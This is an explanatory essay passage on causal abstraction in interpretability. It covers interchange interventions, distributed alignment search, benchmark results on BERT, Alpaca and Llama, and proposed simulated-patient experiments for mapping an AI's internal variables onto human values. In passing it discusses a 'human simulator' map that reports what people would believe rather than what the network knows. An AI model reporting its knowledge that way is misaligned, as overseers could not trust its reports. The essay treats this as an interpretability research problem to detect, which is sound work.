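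Comparing the **simplicity** of maps is more informative than setting a fixed limit on it. In the task with names, an eight-layer map worked at every stage of training, while maps with one or two layers worked only later. The size of the smallest map that works can therefore be informative even when the existence of a map isn't. For the patient, we could compare the smallest map that works on the trained network with the smallest that does equally well on the raw records or on an untrained copy of the network. If they are the same size, we have no evidence that the map uses what the AI has learned. Favoring short maps isn't enough, though, since a human simulator can be shorter than the correct translation.

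**Generalization** has the best justification, because a map for values is needed mainly in new situations. But it is hard to choose test cases that are new in the right way. The untrained network passed with new sentences but failed with new names, and parasite features passed on held-out examples. The swab map would keep passing on new patients until strain 3 arrived.

The conditions for natural latents restrict the variable but not the map. They would exclude a record's number, because two blood samples don't reveal it, but they allow a map that ignores the AI's conclusions and reads Sick directly from one of the samples. That map gives the right answer as long as each sample reveals whether the patient is sick. It goes wrong when an action breaks that connection, for example by contaminating the sample.

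A more direct check would be to damage the parts of the AI that track infections and see whether the map's answers get worse. The answers of a map that diagnoses patients from the raw record wouldn't change, so the check would detect it. But a human simulator that relies on the AI's forecasts of what people will observe would get worse along with those forecasts, so the check wouldn't distinguish it from a translator.

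## What tests on trained networks have found

Trained networks are convenient for testing causal abstraction because researchers can read and change any number inside them. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with weather, brains and economies, whose detailed variables nobody can access so exactly. In these tests, the network is again the detailed model, and the coarse model is a researcher's guess about how the network performs a task.

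### Swapping part of a network's state

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, explain the method with a network that adds three digits, x, y and z. A person might add the first two digits and then add the third. As a causal model, this has two intermediate variables, S = x + y and w = z, and the output is S + w. The hypothesis is that the network holds S at some location, meaning a particular group of neurons. An interchange intervention tests this in five steps:

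1. Choose two inputs. The base is (1, 2, 3), which adds up to 6, and the source is (4, 5, 6), which adds up to 15.
2. Work out what the causal model predicts. S is 3 for the base and 9 for the source. If we set S to 9 and leave the rest of the base alone, the output should be 9 + 3 = 12.
3. Run the network on the source and record its state at the location.
4. Run the network on the base, overwrite its state at the location with the recorded one, and let the later layers finish the calculation.
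5. Compare the outputs. The network passes if its output is 12.

Other outputs are informative too.

| What the location holds | Network's output after the swap |
|---|---|
| nothing that affects the output | 6 |
| one of the three digits | 9 |
| x + y | 12 |
| x and y, not yet added | 12 |
| x and z, or y and z | 12 |
| all three digits, or their sum | 15 |

One pair of inputs isn't enough, since three rows of the table give 12. If we change the source to (4, 5, 3), a location that holds x and z gives 9, while one that holds x + y still gives 12. The 1,000 possible inputs form a million ordered pairs. If the network passes on every pair for S, and on every pair for w at another location, the causal model is a constructive abstraction of the network. But no pair can distinguish a location that holds x + y from one that holds x and y separately, because swapping both digits always has the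 same effect as swapping their sum.

The method copies states from real inputs instead of inserting arbitrary numbers. We know what S should be when the input is (4, 5, 6), but an arbitrary state might never occur in normal use, and then we couldn't use the causal model to interpret it.

Networks rarely pass on every pair, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of pairs on which the network's output matches the causal model's prediction. This score needs a baseline because a location with no effect on the output can still pass on some pairs. In the addition task, such a location would pass about 7% of the time, because x + y is sometimes the same in both inputs. In a task with yes-or-no answers, it could pass half the time or more.

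*PLOT* (2026) notes that a high score supports the match on the pairs tested but doesn't establish an exact abstraction. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) points out that the score uses only the causal model's output and ignores its variables, equations and graph.

### Learning which direction to swap

A network may not keep each variable in its own neurons. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show this with a tiny network that checks whether two inputs, p and q, are both 1. It has two neurons:

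h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q

h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q

The network answers "yes" if h₁ + h₂ is above 1.8, which gives the right answer for all four possible inputs.

Suppose we guess that h₁ holds p. The base is p = 0, q = 1, which sets the neurons to −0.34 and 0.94. The source is p = 1, q = 1, which sets them to 0.60 and 1.28. If we change p to 1 in the base, both inputs are 1, so the answer should be "yes". But when we copy the value of h₁ from the source into the base, the sum is 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, and the network answers "no".

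The guess was wrong, but the network does store p and q separately. Its two neurons hold them rotated by 20 degrees. If we rotate the neurons' values back, the new coordinates are exactly p and q. If we then swap the first coordinate and undo that rotation, the neurons' values become 0.60 and 1.28, which add up to 1.88, and the network outputs "yes".

Distributed alignment search finds such rotations automatically. It starts with a random rotation of the network's state and assigns some of the rotated coordinates to each causal variable. For many pairs of inputs, it rotates the state, swaps the assigned coordinates, rotates back and runs the rest of the network. It then adjusts the rotation, but not the network, to bring the outputs closer to the causal model's predictions.

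Allowing only rotations guards against the meaningless matches that Sutter and colleagues found with unrestricted maps. The rotation can also serve as part of an abstraction map τ, since someone could read a variable's value from its rotated coordinates.

### Early results on language and matching

In 2021, Geiger and colleagues applied interchange interventions to language inference. In this task, a network reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. For example, "every baker eats no bread" contradicts "no angry baker eats no bread". A tree of rules generated the right answers by comparing the two sentences' nouns and adjectives, then combining the results to compare longer phrases, up to the whole sentences.

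After training on this task, BERT, an early language model, got 88.5% of new examples right. An older type of network got only 46.3% right, although it had scored 99.4% on its training examples. The researchers wanted to know whether BERT did better because it had learned something like the tree.

They tested one part of the tree at a time, using 1,000 examples that the network had answered correctly. They looked for the largest set of examples in which every swap worked, including at least one swap that should change the answer, rather than averaging over pairs. BERT had sizable sets for almost every part of the tree, and the older network's sets were much smaller. This suggests that BERT had learned many of the tree's comparisons, but not that it used the whole tree at once, because each part had its own causal model and set of examples.

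The researchers also trained probes to detect the relation between the two sentences' object phrases, such as "no bread". The probes detected it at nearly every location tested, but interchange interventions showed it affecting the answer in the right way at only a few. A network can therefore carry information at a location without using it there.

Alignment search gave clearer results in a 2023 test that used the same matching task as Sutter and colleagues, with two pairs of items. For a causal model with one variable for each pair, alignment search reached an accuracy of 1.00. A search through groups of individual neurons reached only 0.60, where guessing gives 0.50. A rival causal model, whose only intermediate variable was the identity of the first item, never scored above 0.55. These scores are the best of three runs and were measured on the same data that the search used, so they are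 stronger evidence that a good rotation exists than that it generalizes well.

Geiger and colleagues then checked for the problem seen in the addition table, where a location holds x and y instead of their sum. They learned a second rotation to try to split each variable into the values it is computed from. In the matching task this failed, with an accuracy of about 0.51, so the network had worked out whether the first pair matched.

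A second task had the opposite result. BERT had to judge pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "taxi" in one and "car" in the other. A variable for whether one word implies the other scored 1.00, but the second rotation split it into the identities of the two words with an accuracy of up to 0.98. The location that seemed to store the conclusion stored the two words instead, and BERT could have drawn the conclusion from them later. Similarly, a location that passes every test for Sick might hold only a patient's test results.

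### The price-judging study

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, extended alignment search to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters. Their version also learns how many coordinates to assign to each variable. Alpaca had to answer "yes" only if a price fell between two limits, and it got 85% of these questions right without any special training.

Suppose the price in the base is $1.00 and the limits are $2.00 and $6.00, so the right answer is "no". In the source, the price is $5.00 and the limits are $3.00 and $7.00, so the right answer is "yes". One causal model has a variable for whether the price is above the lower limit, which is false for the base and true for the source. If we copy "true" into the base, the answer should become "yes", because $1.00 is already below the upper limit of $6.00.

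The researchers compared four causal models, each of which would solve the task perfectly.

| Intermediate variables | Best accuracy | Accuracy with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| whether the price is above the lower limit | 0.90 | about 0.50 |
| whether it is above the lower limit, and whether it is below the upper one | 0.86 | about 0.50 |
| the midpoint between the limits | 0.70 | about 0.60 |
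| the pair of limits | 0.72 | about 0.60 |

Alpaca therefore seems to compare the price with each limit. One of the two best causal models is a coarser version of the other, so they don't conflict. Wu and colleagues also say that a perfect score would identify a correct causal structure, but perhaps not the only one.

The best evidence comes from tests in new situations. A rotation learned with limits of $5.49 and $8.49 scored 0.94 with those limits and 0.95 with new limits of $2.51 and $5.51. Other rotations still scored 0.83 when the prompt began with irrelevant text, or asked for "True" or "False" instead of "yes" or "no".

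As a control, the researchers ran the search on a network of the same design with random weights. Some locations scored as high as 0.69, about the score from always giving the most common answer. But these scores fell to zero in every test on new situations. Without those tests, a score of 0.70 for a trained network would be hard to interpret.

### A shared benchmark

Researchers had tested their methods on different tasks and scored them differently, which made the results hard to compare. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced a common benchmark, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. One part of it supplies causal models and pairs of inputs, and tests whether each method can find a given variable inside a network, such as the carried 1 in addition, which *Parasite Features* later studied.

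The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B, the largest network in the benchmark, at the layer where each method did best. The last column gives the score for swapping the network's whole state at one position in the text, which changes every variable stored there.

| Variable | Alignment search | Whole state |
|---|---|---|
| the answer to a multiple-choice question | 100% | 100% |
| the position of the right choice in the list | 91% | 68% |
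| the continent a city is on | 83% | 62% |
| the language people speak in a city | 70% | 57% |
| the country a city is in | 64% | 53% |
| the carried one in addition | 65% | 45% |

The questions about cities are the most relevant to values, because they test whether we can change one thing without changing the rest. If we change only the country that the network associates with Paris, the network should name a different country but still put Paris in Europe. Half of the tests check the attribute that was swapped, and half check another one. Alignment search only partly succeeded in separating the attributes, even though the causal model specified what to look for.

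Unsupervised methods did worse. Features from sparse autoencoders, which are learned without a causal model, were generally no better than individual neurons. For a city's continent, the features scored 72%, compared with 80% for neurons. The causal model still helped to choose which features or neurons to swap. These results are discouraging for anyone who hopes to extract an AI system's variables first and match them to human concepts afterward.

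The evidence for a carry variable was weak in Llama and no better than chance in Gemma 2, a smaller model. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the networks may have no such variable or store it nonlinearly. The benchmark also leaves out every example the network gets wrong, so it doesn't test whether a causal model can explain its mistakes.

The benchmark later became the basis of a competition. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report that the only team to enter this part of the competition added nonlinear functions to alignment search. On Llama, the simpler of the team's two methods raised the best score for a city's country from 64% to 79%, and for its language from 70% to 79%. The score for the carried one in addition stayed at 65%. Arad and colleagues warn that the nonlinear maps may have learned to compute the variables instead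 of finding them in the model, so the gains need to be checked with more controls.

### When a causal model fits only some inputs

A score of 70% could mean that a causal model is mostly right, or that it is a misleading description that happens to predict many outputs. Pîslar studied this problem in a GPT-2 small model fine-tuned to add three numbers from 1 to 10. In the first four layers, alignment search could find each number separately. By the last layer, it could find only the total. In the layers between, no causal model with a partial sum fitted perfectly, but the one that added the first two numbers first fitted best. The network seemed to be at different stages of the calculation for different inputs.

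The study therefore assigned different causal models to different inputs. The gain was clearest on a second task, working out whether short logical expressions are true. When every swap had to succeed, a single causal model covered at most about half of the 64 possible inputs, while some combinations of two covered 75% or 88%. When only 80% of swaps had to succeed, every causal model covered every input, so a score of 80% could not distinguish between models with different intermediate variables.

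Some of the combined models' improvement also comes from selecting the successes, since the procedure assigns inputs to a causal model by checking which swaps succeed. That part of the improvement has nothing to do with the network. An explanation of why the inputs differ would be more convincing. *Bucketing the Good Apples* looks for one by training classifiers on sparse autoencoder features to tell the two groups of inputs apart.

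### Whether methods isolate one concept

The tests above mostly look for one variable at a time. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied several concepts together, including a text's sentiment, subject area, tense, and active or passive voice. They found that each concept was spread over many features, each of which usually responded only to that concept.

They then found that changing one feature often affected many concepts, even in idealized settings. This happened although the features barely interacted with one another, so keeping two features in separate parts of the network's state didn't ensure that each controlled only one concept. A feature can indicate a concept well but be a poor means of changing it, which makes it harder to test a map by changing one valued thing at a time.

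### Newer tests on larger systems

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) used alignment search to study how Llama reasons about cyclic concepts such as months, which start again after the last one. It found that Llama uses ordinary base-10 addition. People might instead count through the calendar, so someone who bases a causal model on their own counting could fail to find that model in the network, even if the network's answers are right.

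*Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) comes closer to variables about the physical world. The robot's network receives a view of two objects in two places and a request for one of them. The causal model has variables for the layout of the scene, the requested object and the location to reach for, and it predicts whether the robot reaches left or right. Changing each variable produces a different pattern of reaches across three comparisons, so researchers can tell from the pattern which variable a swap has changed.

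These are facts about the robot's surroundings, and a person could plausibly care where an object is. But the causal model covers only how the network chooses a location. It has no variables for the robot's path, grip or speed, and it doesn't predict what happens to the object afterward.

### A network's calculation and the world it models

Researchers have used causal abstraction to find states in several networks that play the role of a variable people understand, and the better matches also held in new situations. But most of the causal models have only one or two intermediate variables, and researchers wrote them for narrow tasks with known answers.

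The larger gap is that the causal models describe a network's calculation, while a person's values are about the world. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, for instance, uses the theory to explain what it takes for a system to carry out a computation. The order of steps in a calculation can differ from the order of causes in the world. For example, a network that reads about a cough and infers an illness computes Sick from Cough, but the illness causes the cough.

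If we overwrite the network's state for Cough with "no cough", its estimate of Sick should fall, because a patient who isn't coughing is less likely to be ill. In the person's model, suppressing a cough leaves the illness unchanged, so the network would fail a test that compared the two results. Yet the same network might correctly predict that cough syrup doesn't cure the illness. The test would be mistaken because it treats a change in the network's evidence about the patient as a change to the patient.

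To test whether two models of the world agree, we should intervene in the world that the network is modeling. For instance, we could tell the network that the patient takes cough syrup, let it predict the result, and use τ to read Sick from its state. We could still use interchange interventions to check that the network relies on that part of its state when it predicts what happens next.

### An experiment closer to the problem of values

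Researchers could run such a test in a simulated world, because they would know every fact about it. They could simulate patients with two bacterial strains, coughs and several treatments, and train a network to predict what each treatment does. The training data would contain no variable called Sick. Researchers would first use interchange interventions to confirm that the network tracks the strains.

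The human model should come from participants instead of the researchers. Participants could see some of the simulated patients, learn to predict their coughs, and say what they expect various treatments to do. The researchers would then fit τ using only ordinary cases, where participants can tell who is sick, and test it on treatments that nobody had seen.

Average accuracy on untreated patients would be a poor measure of success. If the probabilities are those in the two-strain example and both strains are equally likely to cause a cough, a map that takes Sick directly from the cough is correct for about 87% of untreated patients, and a map that ignores strain 2 is correct for about 92%. Both scores would look good on the existing benchmarks.

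Using the maps to choose treatments would reveal errors in both, since the first overrates cough suppressants and the second overrates the drug against strain 1. Researchers could score each map by how much true expected utility the person loses when a system uses it to choose.

The simulation could also include a recording of the patient's bedroom that some actions silence. A direct translator and a human simulator would then give different answers, and the researchers would know which was right. They could also compare the map with maps fitted to an untrained network and to the raw patient records.

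A final version should test a case with no correct match. Researchers could train a network to predict only how well patients breathe, in a world where inflammation affects breathing and infection doesn't, and confirm that the network doesn't represent infections. A good method should then report that Sick has no counterpart in the network, instead of returning the closest match.
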